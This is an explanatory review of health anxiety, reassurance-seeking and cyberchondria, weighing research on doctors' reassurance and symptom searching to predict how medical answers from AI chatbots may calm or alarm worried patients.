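# Reassurance and health anxiety: how medical information from AI chatbots calms or alarms patients

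## Health anxiety, reassurance and cyberchondria

Health anxiety is worry about having or getting a serious illness. It ranges from ordinary concern to a disorder that disrupts life, and medical information can ease or worsen it. A growing share of that information comes from chatbots built on large language models (LLMs), AI systems that generate text in reply to a user's words.

Suppose a man's calf has been twitching for a week and he asks a chatbot why. He reads in the reply that twitches like his are very common and that tiredness, caffeine or hard exercise can cause them. He also reads that in rare cases they are an early sign of motor neurone disease, a fatal illness of the nerves that control the muscles, and that he should see a doctor if the leg grows weak or thin. He suspects the coffee he has been drinking and goes to bed reassured.

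Another man with the same calf symptom gets the same reply, which contains nothing false, but he stops at the words "motor neurone disease". He stands on his toes to test the leg, decides that the left is weaker than the right, and asks the chatbot what early weakness feels like.

### The terms

Colenutt and Daniels (2025), in *Adaptation and validation of the Health Anxiety Inventory (short version)*, place health anxiety on a continuum. At the low end, worry is useful because it can prompt a woman to book an appointment about a new lump. At the high end, thoughts of illness become a preoccupation and precautions become excessive. The review *Illness Anxiety Disorder* distinguishes disease conviction, in which people are convinced they already have a disease, from the fear of contracting one.

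Illness anxiety disorder is a diagnosis at the severe end of the health anxiety continuum. The American Psychiatric Association introduced it in 2013, when it retired the term hypochondriasis. It applies to people who have been preoccupied with serious illness for at least six months but have mild or no physical symptoms. For example, a man with no bowel trouble and three clear colonoscopies who still spends his evenings reading about bowel cancer could qualify for this diagnosis. When physical symptoms are a large part of the distress, clinicians usually diagnose somatic symptom disorder instead.

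Reassurance is information or comfort that lowers worry about illness, whether or not the worry comes back. A doctor who looks at a mole and calls it harmless gives reassurance. Reassurance-seeking means repeatedly asking for confirmation that one is safe after already getting an answer, as when the patient shows the mole to his wife every night for a month. Freeston, Tiplady and colleagues (2020) note in *Towards a model of uncertainty distress in the context of Coronavirus (COVID-19)* that this habit occurs across the anxiety disorders, though clinicians often see it as a particular feature of obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD), in which people have intrusive thoughts and repeat acts such as checking or asking to relieve the distress.

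Cyberchondria is repeated online searching about health that increases distress, so even a long evening of searching doesn't count if it ends in calm. In Harvard's *Should you ask ChatGPT for medical advice?*, Adam Rodman, an internist and AI researcher at Harvard Medical School, gives the classic example of someone who googles a headache and ends up reading about glioblastoma multiforme, an aggressive brain tumour. Yang and Xu (2025), in *Impact of Cyberchondria on Health and Quality of Life*, treat cyberchondria as an abnormal pattern of behaviour, not a diagnosis. It's most common among people with high health anxiety, but people can have health anxiety without it, for example if they are so frightened of illness that they avoid reading anything medical.

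### How the worry keeps going

The standard account of why health anxiety lasts is Paul Salkovskis and Hilary Warwick's cognitive-behavioural model, in which the things people do to feel safe keep them anxious. The man with the calf is a typical example.

*Health anxiety and healthcare costs in Japanese individuals* summarises a model in which a person can misinterpret either a change in the body or a piece of medical information as a sign of illness. For example, a man who notices a twitch in his leg might think he has motor neurone disease. To ease his fear, he might test the leg, see another doctor, search websites or ask for reassurance. The model counts all of these as safety-seeking behaviour, along with avoiding hospitals. An answer makes him feel better for a while, but then he wonders whether he described the twitch properly, or whether the reply would have been different if he had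 mentioned that his foot felt heavy, so he asks again.

The relief from reassurance doesn't last, partly because it rewards asking and so strengthens the urge to ask again. Checking also produces new apparent symptoms, since a calf tested forty times in a day will feel tired, and someone watching for twitches will notice more of them. And anxious patients want to hear that the disease is impossible, which no honest source can tell them.

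Some people find it unbearable that a bad outcome cannot be ruled out completely, a tendency called intolerance of uncertainty. Freeston and colleagues define it more broadly, as being upset by the unknown elements of a situation whether or not the possible outcome is bad. In their account, people act to reduce the uncertainty and often succeed for the moment, but may end up less able to tolerate uncertainty than before. They also cite a meta-analysis of illness studies in which uncertainty about one's condition correlated with anxiety at about 0.44, a fairly strong link for psychology.

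Clinical guidance reflects this model. According to NHS Scotland's *The Matrix*, a guide to psychological treatments, reassurance relieves people with health anxiety only temporarily, so they seek it repeatedly. There is less research on the individual steps of the model than the confident guidance might suggest. *Symptom Attributions in Illness Anxiety Disorder* found that people with the diagnosis held more catastrophic explanations of symptoms, and fewer harmless ones, than people without it. This fits the model, but the study measured people only once, so the anxiety could as easily have caused the catastrophic explanations as resulted from them. Researchers have separately examined, in trials of doctors' reassurance, whether ordinary patients start worrying again the way anxious ones do.

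### What an answer can change

Salkovskis and Warwick also set out what makes a health threat frightening in the first place. People with severe health anxiety tend to believe that illness is likely, that it would be awful, that they couldn't cope with it and that medicine couldn't do much for them. Salkovskis arranged the four beliefs as a formula for anxiety in general:

**Anxiety = (perceived likelihood × perceived awfulness) ÷ (perceived ability to cope + expected rescue)**

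"Rescue" means outside help, which in illness is mostly treatment. Every term is the person's perception, so their anxiety can be high when the real danger is tiny, or low when it is grave.

Some invented numbers show how the parts interact. Suppose the man with the calf rates the likelihood of motor neurone disease at 2 out of 10, its awfulness at 9, coping at 2 and rescue at 1. His anxiety is then (2 × 9) ÷ (2 + 1), or 6. A reply that convinces him the disease is half as likely lowers the figure to 3. But if the same reply also explains that the disease has no cure and that patients gradually lose the use of their limbs, and his ratings drop to 0 for rescue and 1 for coping, the figure rises to 9. He is then more frightened than before he asked, even though he thinks the disease is less likely.

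A single chatbot reply can push on any of the terms, in either direction:

| Term | Content that lowers anxiety | Content that raises anxiety |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | Most twitches in a healthy adult have a harmless cause | Motor neurone disease appears among the causes, with no hint of how rare it is |
| Awfulness | The likeliest explanations are a nuisance and pass | A description of progressive paralysis |
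| Coping | Something to do: less coffee, more sleep, a note of when it happens | Warning signs that he can't judge for himself |
| Rescue | A doctor can examine the leg and order a nerve test | The disease has no cure |

Advice to see a doctor can affect two terms at once. It raises the prospect of rescue, but a worried reader may also take it as a sign that something is wrong, which raises the perceived likelihood of illness. Long lists of possible causes may also increase anxiety, and experiments have examined their effect.

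The formula is more useful as a checklist than as an exact law. Freeston and colleagues report, from an earlier review of the research, good evidence for likelihood and awfulness separately, but only limited evidence that multiplying them predicts anxiety better than adding them. Very few researchers have tested the full equation with coping and rescue included. The arithmetic above therefore illustrates the theory and shouldn't be used to predict a real patient's anxiety. Even so, a reply that gets the probability right addresses only one of the four beliefs.

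### Momentary, lasting and warranted relief

An answer can "reassure" someone in several senses. Momentary relief is a fall in anxiety just after reading. Relief is lasting if the worry stays away for days or weeks without the person asking again. It is warranted if the person's real risk is low enough to justify it.

Whether relief is warranted and whether it lasts are separate questions. The second man with the calf problem may get a correct answer, which warrants relief, but feel better for only twenty minutes. A woman with an aching jaw and shortness of breath, both possible signs of a heart attack, may read that she has probably strained a muscle and stop worrying altogether. Her lasting relief is false reassurance, meaning calm produced by an answer that understates a real danger, and it would look like a success on a mood questionnaire.

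Alarm should also be judged by whether the symptoms warrant it. A man with one swollen calf after a long flight should worry about a blood clot, and a reply that frightens him into going to hospital has helped him.

To judge whether a patient's calm or alarm is warranted, a researcher has to compare it with a diagnosis, a clinician's judgement of the case, or at least the base rate, which is how common a disease is among people with a given symptom.

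### What the questionnaires measure

Three questionnaires come up again and again in this field, and none of them covers all of that ground.

Researchers usually measure momentary relief with the State-Trait Anxiety Inventory, which has two halves of 20 items each. As *The role of cognitive factors and personality traits* describes it, people rate how they feel "right now" for state anxiety and how they feel "generally" for trait anxiety. The state items include "I am tense" and "I feel calm". Each half is scored from 20 to 80, and by one common banding, given in *Is the mental health of couples with twins more at risk?*, 20 to 37 means little or no anxiety, 38 to 44 moderate anxiety and 45 or more high anxiety. The inventory is not specific to health, so if someone's state score falls from 50 to 36 during a chat about a lump, the chat may have eased their worry about it, or they may have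 relaxed just from sitting down for ten minutes.

The Short Health Anxiety Inventory measures anxiety about illness, usually over the past six months. Salkovskis, Warwick and two colleagues published it in 2002, and Oxford CBT's *Health Anxiety Index* (2022) reproduces all 18 items. For each item, people choose one of four statements scored 0 to 3, so totals range from 0 to 54. In the original research, patients with health anxiety averaged 37.9, people with other anxiety problems 18.5, general practice patients 14.5 and a comparison group 12.2.

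One item, about how people react when a doctor finds nothing wrong, comes very close to distinguishing momentary from lasting relief. The lowest-scoring choice is to be "lastingly relieved", and a higher-scoring one reads "I am initially relieved but the worries always return later." The last four items cover the rest of the formula, including how far a serious illness would ruin one's life and whether modern medicine could help. Because the items cover the past six months, though, a score taken straight after a chat mostly reflects the time before it. Clinicians monitoring treatment shorten this period to a week.

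The inventory can also overstate health anxiety in people who really are ill. Someone with chronic pain will truthfully report constant awareness of aches, which raises their score. Colenutt and Daniels cite estimates of health anxiety of about 25% in multiple sclerosis and 51.5% in chronic pain, but they also report the objection that much of this anxiety is a proportionate response to a frightening condition. Some patients found the inventory's wording insulting. Colenutt and Daniels therefore developed a 12-item version with patients and clinicians and tested it on 315 people with multiple sclerosis, chronic fatigue syndrome or chronic pain, who rated it more acceptable than the original. This matters for chatbots because many people who ask them about symptoms already have a diagnosis.

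Eoin McElroy and Mark Shevlin published the Cyberchondria Severity Scale in 2014. Before then, according to *Conceptualizations of Cyberchondria and Relations to the Anxiety Spectrum*, researchers mostly made do with single questions about how often people searched and how they felt afterwards. The scale has 33 items and a range of 33 to 165. *Health Literacy and Sociodemographic Determinants of Cyberchondria* lists its five parts:

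- compulsion, where searching interrupts the rest of life
- distress
- excessiveness, meaning repeated searches on the same subject
- reassurance
- mistrust of medical professionals

A 12-item version of the Cyberchondria Severity Scale from 2019 leaves out the mistrust questions, which may measure something other than cyberchondria. Powell and Calderon-Smith (2026), in *Trends in the Implementation of the Cyberchondria Severity Scale*, found 117 studies from 2019 to 2024. Of these, 42 used the long form, 38 used the 12-item version and nearly all the rest used some other variant, so scores often can't be compared directly.

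The "reassurance" subscale is easy to misread because a high score means that the person looked for comfort but doesn't show whether they found it. *Factors Associated With Health Perception and Psychological Well-Being Among Third-Age University Students* describes this subscale in the short form as covering searching that leads people to seek medical support. The items also date from years before anyone could discuss a symptom with a modern chatbot.

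Yang and Xu reviewed 87 studies, all of them cross-sectional, with each person measured once. In 55 of them, cyberchondria scores were associated with anxiety. Searching may make people anxious, and anxious people may search more. Both are probably true, but measuring each person once can't separate the two effects.

### How a chatbot's answer differs from a page of search results

A search engine returns a ranked list of links, and the reader decides which to open. A chatbot combines its material into a single reply, which can appear direct, coherent and authoritative, according to *Generative AI, cyberchondria, and digital health inequality* (Aadam, Daahiye and colleagues, 2026). A worried person no longer has to read ten pages about tumours, but also doesn't see where those pages disagree, which might have been a useful warning that the matter isn't settled.

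A chatbot's reply is also personal. Rodman told Harvard that people share more with an LLM than they would with a search engine, and that some feel they have a relationship with it. The extra detail can improve the answer. A 25-year-old with a twitch and no weakness has good reason to worry less than a generic web page about twitching would suggest, and a chatbot's answer can reflect that if it uses what he typed. But an alarming sentence that mentions his own heavy foot may be harder for him to dismiss than one about patients in general.

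For the cycle of reassurance-seeking, the biggest difference between chatbots and other sources is probably that the conversation has no natural end. Search results get repetitive, a doctor's appointment finishes, and a spouse eventually loses patience, but a chatbot will answer the fortieth question about a symptom as readily as the first. This helps someone with one remaining doubt, who can ask about it and stop, but it also lets someone caught in the cycle get brief relief again within seconds, at any time.

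In the nursing research that Freeston and colleagues draw on, a patient may be uncertain because nobody knows the answer yet, because someone explained it badly, because the patient didn't understand, or because sources conflict. Chatbots should be good at clearing up a bad explanation, but they can't supply a fact that only a scan or time will reveal. They can also add to the conflicting information, since the same model may give different answers to identical questions, as Aadam and colleagues point out. Anyone who asks the same question five times in search of certainty is likely to notice the differences.

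This makes it plausible that chatbots could worsen cyberchondria in people prone to it. Aadam and colleagues, writing in October 2026, call that a hypothesis and say there is not yet direct evidence of a causal link. Rodman thinks the effect of chatbots' confident tone in particular has not been studied enough, and he considers chatbots a net good when used appropriately.

### How many people ask, and what they can now use

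KFF's poll *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information*, which the health-policy research group published in March 2026, found that 32% of US adults had used a chatbot for health information in the past year. The same share use social media for this. Search engines are still more widely used, with about 68% of adults having ever used one for medical advice, according to Harvard. Most chatbot users in the KFF poll wanted quick advice, though trouble affording or getting care also played a part, especially for younger adults.

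NORC's *One Year Later, Use of AI for Health Information Jumps* found the biggest increases in use among first-time users and adults aged 45 and older. Trust was slightly higher among people without regular access to care, some of whom may get no answer other than the chatbot's.

*From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Yam, 2026) reports on a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 US adults conducted in June 2026. It found that people use chatbots to diagnose themselves and to learn more about lab results or treatments, among other reasons, and that nearly all of those who use them for health find the information helpful. But "helpful" could be the answer of someone the chatbot calmed, someone it scared into seeing a doctor, or someone who has asked it the same question every night since.

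Technology companies have meanwhile built products for these questions. In *Big Tech and the Rise of Consumer-Facing Health AI Assistants*, Athni (2026) surveyed five of them in April. Verily, a sister company of Google, had launched Verily Me in late 2025. OpenAI's ChatGPT Health, Anthropic's Claude for Healthcare and Amazon's One Medical Health AI followed in January 2026, and Microsoft announced Copilot Health in March, at first with a waiting list. All five can draw on a user's medical records, and several also take data from watches and other wearables. ChatGPT Health and Verily Me were free.

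More data should allow better-founded answers, but it also gives a worried person more to ask about, such as an overnight rise in heart rate that they would never have felt. Athni lists patient anxiety among the concerns about these products, alongside misdiagnosis and overreliance. The products differ in how directly they connect users with clinicians. ChatGPT Health and Claude for Healthcare mainly explain records and help people prepare for appointments, and Copilot Health adds a directory of doctors. Amazon's assistant can book a visit or transfer the user to a clinician at One Medical, Amazon's clinic chain. At Verily, licensed clinicians review the records and make recommendations.

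## Earlier evidence on doctors' reassurance and web searches

Research on doctors' reassurance is a better guide to how long relief lasts than research on web searches, because one team followed its patients for a year. Searching the web is more like using a chatbot, but much of the research on it measured anxiety only once or not at all.

### Normal test results

Doctors sometimes order a test that they expect to come back normal, hoping the result will reassure the patient. Rolfe and Burton checked whether this works by pooling 14 randomised trials with 3,828 patients. These patients had symptoms but only a 0.5 to 3% chance of serious disease, according to TheNNT's *Diagnostic Testing in Low Pretest Probability Patients for Patient Reassurance*, a summary for clinicians. Researchers had assigned some patients to have a test, most often an endoscopy for indigestion, and the rest to go without.

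*Normal diagnostic test results do not reassure patients*, a commentary by Petrie and Sherriff (2013), summarizes trials that compared patients who had diagnostic tests with patients who did not. In the three trials that measured worry about illness, the odds of being worried were 0.87 times as high with a test as without one, but the margin of error ran from 0.55 to 1.39, so the true effect could easily be zero. Two trials found no effect on general anxiety. In ten trials, symptoms were as likely to persist in tested patients as in untested ones. Tested patients went back to the doctor a little less often, which TheNNT calculates as one repeat visit avoided for about every 20 people tested.

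The title of Petrie and Sherriff's commentary claims more than the trials show. The trials compared tested patients with untested ones, who had also seen a doctor and may also have grown calmer, so they show only that the test added little. Rolfe and Burton also counted anything up to three months as short term, so their figures aren't suited to detecting relief that lasts a few hours. The margin of error, which extends down to 0.55, allows for a useful benefit that three trials were too small to confirm. Many of the trials date from the 1980s, and the patients in all of them knew whether they had been tested.

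Petrie and Sherriff suggest that a normal test result may fail to calm patients because they may have already settled on a frightening explanation, and may take "normal" to mean that the doctor hasn't found the problem yet. They recommend explaining before the test what it looks for and what a normal result would mean. Afterwards, they think it is better for the doctor to offer a likely harmless cause than to say only that nothing is seriously wrong.

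Petrie and colleagues had already tried this in a trial of patients having tests for chest pain. Before the test, some patients got a pamphlet about normal results, some got a discussion, and a control group got neither. *Encounters between medical specialists and patients with medically unexplained physical symptoms*, a literature overview, lists average reassurance scores after the test of 35.8 for the control group, 39.2 for the pamphlet group and 42.0 for the discussion group, where higher means more reassured. The difference was still there a month later. But in a British pilot trial, *An intervention to reassure patients about test results*, going over a pamphlet's information with a nurse didn't significantly improve reassurance. Every patient in the pilot received the pamphlet, so it couldn't show how much the pamphlet itself helped.

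### How long the relief lasted, and for whom

In *Responses of consecutive patients to reassurance after gastroscopy*, Lucock, Morley and colleagues (1997) measured worry often enough to track relief as it came and went. They recruited 60 patients who were about to have a gastroscopy, in which a doctor examines the stomach with a camera. Ten had findings that made reassurance inappropriate. The same experienced consultant told each of the other 50 that nothing was seriously wrong.

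The patients rated how worried they were about their health and how strongly they believed that something was seriously wrong. They did this just before and just after seeing the consultant, and again a day, a week, a month and a year later. Lucock and colleagues had also given them a health anxiety questionnaire a week before the procedure and used the scores to divide them into three groups of roughly equal size.

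Forty-nine of the fifty patients said they felt reassured, and one did not answer. Worry and belief in illness fell in all three health-anxiety groups straight after the consultation. But in the most anxious group, both had almost returned to their earlier level within 24 hours and remained there a year later. The middle group generally stayed reassured. The least anxious patients had little worry to begin with and stayed that way.

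Lucock and colleagues found that scores on the questionnaire predicted later worry about health even after allowing for general anxiety, measured with the State-Trait Anxiety Inventory. The correlation between health anxiety before the procedure and later worry about health was 0.45 after a week and 0.70 after a month. At one year it was 0.30, which was not statistically significant in so small a sample.

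This is the clearest evidence in the older research that patients can feel immediate relief that doesn't last, but it comes from 50 people and one doctor. Lucock and colleagues chose some of their analyses after seeing the results. They had no comparison group, and the patients gave their "before" rating shortly before someone put a tube down their throat, so part of the immediate fall in worry may have been relief that the procedure was over. But that wouldn't explain why the worry returned so quickly in one group and not in the others.

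Lucock and colleagues point out that hospital specialists who don't meet a patient again may see only the initial relief and believe their reassurance worked, even if the worry came back the next day.

Anxiety can also fall after a consultation for reasons largely unrelated to reassurance. In *Reassurance and the anxious cancer patient*, researchers observed how much reassurance doctors gave and what kind. Patients' general anxiety fell after the first consultation, but the size of the fall was unrelated to the amount or type of reassurance. A week later, anxiety was rising in patients whose doctors had offered a plan as reassurance. These patients had good reason to be afraid, so the finding may not apply to someone with a harmless twitch. Still, it shows why a drop in anxiety at the end of a conversation is weak evidence that the comforting parts caused it.

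Relief may last longer when the symptom has an explanation. According to *Reconceptualizing negative endoscopy as a positive contextual indicator*, the calm that follows a clear endoscopy often fades within weeks if the symptoms continue and nobody has explained them. People who struggle to tolerate uncertainty are especially vulnerable, because a clear result rules out some conditions without identifying the cause of their symptoms.

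### Explaining and soothing

A doctor can try to calm the man with the twitching calf in two ways. She can be warm, say she understands why he is frightened, and tell him not to worry. Or she can explain what makes healthy muscles twitch, say why her examination points away from motor neurone disease, and agree with him on what to do if the leg changes. *Cognitive and affective reassurance and patient outcomes in primary care* (Pincus, Holt and colleagues, 2013) calls the first affective reassurance and the second cognitive reassurance.

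They took the distinction from a theory by Coia and Morley, who argued that soothing works quickly but wears off. When the man's calf twitches again at midnight, he has no doctor with him and no new way to understand the twitch. An explanation takes longer to give and to absorb, but he can use it on his own. Coia and Morley also claimed that soothing makes it harder for a patient to take in an explanation, because someone who already feels better has less reason to concentrate.

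Pincus and colleagues looked for studies that measured both kinds of reassurance in a consultation and then followed the patients. They found 16 such studies among 16,059 abstracts. Most involved mixed groups of patients in general practice.

In eight studies, patients whose doctors explained more left the consultation more satisfied, better able to cope or less concerned. In seven, their symptoms later improved more, and in three they used less healthcare. Three studies linked soothing with greater satisfaction or ability to cope, while two linked it with lower satisfaction and more concern. In three of the better-designed studies, patients who received more soothing had worse symptoms or improved less.

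Doctors may comfort the patients who are doing worst, in which case comfort would be associated with poor recovery even if it did no harm. Pincus and colleagues take this possibility seriously, although two of the three studies with unfavourable results adjusted for patients' condition at the start, and the third found no link between initial pain and how the doctor communicated. Most of the studies followed patients for no more than four months, and none assigned doctors to explain or to soothe, so they can't establish whether comfort itself worsens recovery.

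Later research has been more favorable to soothing, and Coia and Morley's claim that comfort crowds out explanation now looks too strong. In *Testing a Model of Consultation-based Reassurance and Back Pain Outcomes*, patients who felt that their doctor had given general reassurance also felt more able to cope after the consultation, and reported slightly less pain three months later. *Patient-centered consultations for persons with musculoskeletal conditions* divides reassurance into gathering information, building a relationship, general reassurance and explanation, and reports links between all four and patient outcomes.

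Trials, as well as observations of doctors, support explanation as a way to reassure patients. Adrian Traeger and colleagues pooled trials of patient education for low back pain and concluded, in a passage quoted by The Incidental Economist, that structured education from trained practitioners reassures patients more than usual care. They estimated that teaching 17 patients prevents one later visit, which is about as good as Rolfe and Burton's figure for diagnostic tests and doesn't require procedures such as endoscopy.

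### What people find when they search a symptom

Search engines offer explanations for symptoms without a doctor to say how likely each one is. In *Cyberchondria* (2009), Microsoft researchers White and Horvitz examined how much this distorts what people read. For three common symptoms, they counted how often web pages mentioned the symptom with each of two harmless causes and one serious one. They did this for a random sample of 40 million pages, the top ten results from a general search engine, and the top ten from a medical search site. The table gives the serious cause's share of the mentions.

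| Symptom | Serious cause | Random web pages | General search | Medical search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headache | Brain tumour | 3% | 26% | 0% |
| Muscle twitches | Amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS) | 7% | 50% | 0% |
| Chest pain | Heart attack | 15% | 37% | 10% |

ALS is the main form of motor neurone disease. In those years, it made up half of the mentions that someone searching for muscle twitches would have found, although only about one American in 55,000 develops it in a given year. That rate is for the whole population. White and Horvitz had no figure for people with twitches, but the rate among them must still be far below one in two. Ten results per symptom is a small sample, and search engines have changed since, but the calculation still shows how accurate pages can together give a very misleading impression of likelihood.

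White and Horvitz also surveyed 515 Microsoft employees, and about three-quarters had at least once treated the order of search results as a ranking of how likely the illnesses were. The researchers suspected that frightened readers could make the distortion worse. If worried people click on pages about brain tumours more than on pages about caffeine withdrawal, a search engine that learns from clicks will rank the tumour pages higher. *Conceptualizations of Cyberchondria and Relations to the Anxiety Spectrum* describes a later experiment in which White and Horvitz found that people were more likely to choose results with alarming wording, such as "heart attack", in the caption.

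### How often searches escalate

White and Horvitz then studied 11 months of browsing records from people who had agreed to share them, and picked out 8,732 who had searched for at least one of 12 symptoms. They defined an "escalation" as a session that moved from a symptom to a serious illness or a graver version of the complaint, such as from "headache" to "brain tumor treatment".

Of 11,158 sessions, their software classed 5.3% as escalations and 7.4% as moves towards a harmless explanation. It classed the other 87.3% as neither, but it missed many cases of both. When the researchers read 250 of the "neither" sessions, they found serious illnesses in 31.4% and harmless explanations in 17.9%. If those rates hold for all the "neither" sessions, about a third of the whole sample escalated and about a quarter moved towards a harmless explanation.

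The higher figure is also unreliable, because some of the extra cases were sessions in which the person searched for the illness before the symptom, or typed both at once. Someone who searches for "brain tumour" and then looks up headaches was worried before the search engine showed them any results. The true rate of escalation, the most famous statistic in this field, probably lies between 5% and a third.

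People viewed about 29 pages in sessions that escalated, compared with 16 in sessions that ended in a harmless explanation. The sessions that escalated also included a larger share of medical pages from universities, governments and non-profit organisations. Sending people to reputable sources may therefore not be enough to prevent escalation, since a reputable page on headaches will also mention tumours.

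Of the 700 people who moved in either direction, only 21 moved in both. White and Horvitz took this as a sign that some people are predisposed to escalate, but these users averaged only about two symptom-related sessions each, so few had much chance to move in both directions.

In the browsing records, 13.5% of the users returned to the same symptom or illness in a later session, and for 5.5% a medical worry interrupted a session that had begun with something else. A longer study by White and Horvitz, *Studies of the Onset and Persistence of Medical Concerns in Search Logs* (2012), followed how medical concerns persisted and changed what people searched for afterwards.

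None of these records show how anyone felt. White and Horvitz acknowledge that a student writing an essay on brain tumours and a man convinced that he has one can produce the same records. In their survey, however, about 38% of respondents said that searching for health information had made them more anxious, and most of those blamed pages that mentioned serious explanations. Almost a quarter said that something online had led them to make an appointment they wouldn't otherwise have made. Of those, 73% said the doctor had shown them that their worries weren't justified. Some of the other 27% may have been right to go.

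The respondents were volunteers from a single technology company, and only about one in ten employees who received the survey completed it. People with bad experiences may have been more likely to reply.

### Who feels worse after searching

Averages can hide opposite reactions. In a 2016 survey by Doherty-Torstrick and colleagues, people high in health anxiety felt worse after searching for their symptoms, while those low in it felt relief. Lucock and colleagues found roughly the same division among gastroscopy patients, except that the anxious patients felt better at first and worse the next day, whereas the anxious searchers felt worse straight away, or at least remembered it that way.

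*Use of Web-Based Health Services in Individuals With and Without Symptoms*, a German survey, found a similar pattern. People with symptoms of hypochondria used online health services more often and in greater variety, and changed their behaviour more in response to what they read. They made up 25.5% of the sample, compared with an estimated 6.7% of the general population. The researchers recruited mainly through health information websites, where anxious people are easier to find, so the survey doesn't measure how common these symptoms are.

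Psychologists disagree about whether searching online immediately raises or lowers an anxious person's anxiety. *Conceptualizations of Cyberchondria and Relations to the Anxiety Spectrum* describes two main positions. Starcevic and Berle argue that people search for reassurance but don't find it, and immediately become more anxious. Others see searching as ordinary reassurance-seeking, which brings relief at first but prolongs the worry. The review favours the second view and adds that the relief is unpredictable. Occasional comfort may keep an anxious person searching for the same reason that occasional wins keep a gambler playing.

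The same review pooled seven studies with 3,069 people and found a correlation of 0.63 between cyberchondria and health anxiety. An earlier meta-analysis of ten studies by McMullan and colleagues found 0.62. These correlations are strong for psychology, partly because the usual cyberchondria scale includes questions about how much distress searching causes, so an anxious person will score high on it almost by definition. We therefore can't infer from the 0.63 figure how anxious people are if they merely search a lot.

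Singh and Brown came closer to observing the reaction as it happened, in a laboratory study where participants searched for health information. About 60% escalated at least once, and highly health-anxious people were more likely to do so. Escalation was followed by higher anxiety whether or not the person had been health-anxious beforehand. This suggests that health anxiety matters partly by leading people to frightening pages, and that those pages can also alarm people without health anxiety. But participants chose their own searches, so some may have escalated because they were already growing anxious.

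### Two studies that found no rise in anxiety

Two larger studies had less discouraging results. Levine and Mehrotra (2021), in *Assessment of Diagnosis and Triage in Validated Case Vignettes Among Nonphysicians*, recruited 5,000 US adults and randomly assigned each of them one of 48 short case descriptions, ranging from minor complaints to heart attacks. Participants imagined that the patient was a close family member, named the most likely diagnoses, judged how urgently the person needed care, and rated how anxious they would be. They then searched the web however they liked, for 12 minutes on average, and answered again.

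Average anxiety was 3.3 out of 5 both before and after the search. The share of people who named the right diagnosis rose from 49.8% to 54.0%, while the share who judged urgency correctly stayed about the same (74.5% before and 74.1% after). In a press release quoted by Big Think, Levine concluded that it is "likely OK to tell our patients to 'Google it'".

That advice is reasonable for the average person with an ordinary question, but the study can't support it for everyone. The participants weren't ill, and imagining a relative with chest pain doesn't cause the kind of worry that keeps people awake. They rated their anxiety at 3.9 for emergencies and 2.6 for cases that needed no doctor, so the question could distinguish a grave case from a trivial one. It is less clear whether it could measure the fear that makes someone go back to searching in the middle of the night.

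An average can also stay the same when people change in opposite directions. Of the 640 people who changed their answers about urgency after searching, 329 went from right to wrong and 311 from wrong to right, so the average hardly moved. Average anxiety could likewise have stayed at 3.3 if searching calmed participants with low health anxiety and alarmed those with high health anxiety, as Doherty-Torstrick and colleagues' survey would suggest. Levine and Mehrotra also had no group that answered twice without searching, so they couldn't tell how repeating the questions would by itself have affected the answers.

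In *A randomized controlled trial of online symptom searching*, Martin, Quaye and colleagues (2019) recruited 300 patients with new, non-urgent symptoms from the waiting rooms of two emergency departments in Baltimore and randomly assigned them to three groups. One group used Google with its health features, including a symptom search tool and information cards that physicians had checked. The second used Google with those features switched off, and the third didn't search. Some of the researchers worked for Google.

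The patients rated their anxiety from 0 (calm) to 30 (anxious) before the search period and again after seeing the clinician. The median scores were as follows.

| Group | Before | After seeing the clinician |
|---|---|---|
| Google with health features | 25 | 15 |
| Google without health features | 20 | 20 |
| No search | 25 | 15 |

The timing of the ratings doesn't support Martin and colleagues' conclusion that searching left anxiety unchanged. Between the first and second ratings, patients in the search groups read about their symptoms, waited, saw a clinician and heard what was probably wrong. If searching raised one woman's anxiety from 25 to 29 and lowered another's from 25 to 20, and the clinician then brought both down to 15, the two women would have the same recorded scores. A third rating, taken after the search and before the consultation, would have shown the difference.

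Because patients were assigned to groups at random, the trial can still help show whether people who search and then see a clinician end up more anxious than people who only see the clinician. There was no sign of this among patients who used Google with health features. The flat anxiety score in the second group is harder to interpret. Ordinary search results may have weakened the clinician's reassurance, but those patients also started out calmer, so their scores had less room to fall. The researchers tested whether anxiety changed within each group but didn't report testing whether the changes differed between groups, which would be needed to support a claim about the health features.

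The trial also tested only light searching. Martin and colleagues report that patients searched for a median of under four minutes, that none clicked through to read more about a condition, and that nearly half had already looked up their symptoms before coming to hospital. Only 13 of the 300 told the clinician about anything they had found online. Patients had help a few minutes away, unlike someone searching alone at home.

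### Why the correlation doesn't show a cause

Searching and anxiety may each increase the other, but something else may also cause both. For example, a woman who finds a lump may become anxious and go online the same evening. Over a longer period, a general intolerance of uncertainty could make a person both more worried and more eager to look things up.

Following people over time helps only a little. If someone searches on Monday and is more anxious on Friday, the search may have caused the anxiety, or the symptom that prompted the search may have got worse. White and Horvitz's records run for months but contain no information about symptoms or mood, so we can't use them to tell which happened.

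Researchers could deal with the problem by randomly assigning people with real symptoms to search or not, then asking how anxious they felt straight afterwards, before any doctor intervened, and again days later. They would also need to report results separately for people with high and low health anxiety. Of the studies described here, only the Baltimore trial randomly assigned people to search or not, but its second measurement came too late. Lucock and colleagues timed their measurements well and split patients by health anxiety, but they studied reassurance from a doctor and had no comparison group.

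Searching probably affects some people's anxiety more than others', which would explain why the effects look so much worse in surveys of anxious people than in studies of the general public. But this is an inference, because each study lacks some of the evidence needed to show it.

### What to expect from chatbots

If chatbots work like earlier sources of reassurance, many people will feel calmer just after a conversation. That would be weak evidence that the chatbot helped, because anxiety also fell in the cancer clinic regardless of how much reassurance the doctor gave. A fair test has to compare the chatbot with another source of information, such as a web search or a leaflet.

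The relief should last for most people but fade quickly for the most health-anxious, perhaps by the next day. A company that asks users to rate a conversation as it ends would get their ratings before the relief fades, just as the gastroscopy consultant would have counted 50 successes. A day later, the company might see some of the same users asking the same question again, but it could mistake their return for satisfaction with the product.

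The research on doctors also suggests that a chatbot that explains why calves twitch and how a doctor would recognise motor neurone disease should do more lasting good than one that tells the user not to worry. It can also check whether the user has understood. But the gastroscopy results suggest the benefit may be limited, because the patients whose worry returned had heard the good news in person from an experienced doctor. There is no record of how well he explained their symptoms.

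A chatbot's reply about muscle twitches can be less alarming than search results, because the chatbot doesn't have to put the most-clicked disease near the top and can state how common a disease is in the same sentence that names it. But a reply that lists fatigue, caffeine and ALS as three bullet points gives ALS, the rarest cause, a third of the list. Anyone who then asks only about ALS has escalated in White and Horvitz's sense, and the chatbot will probably answer with more detail about the disease.

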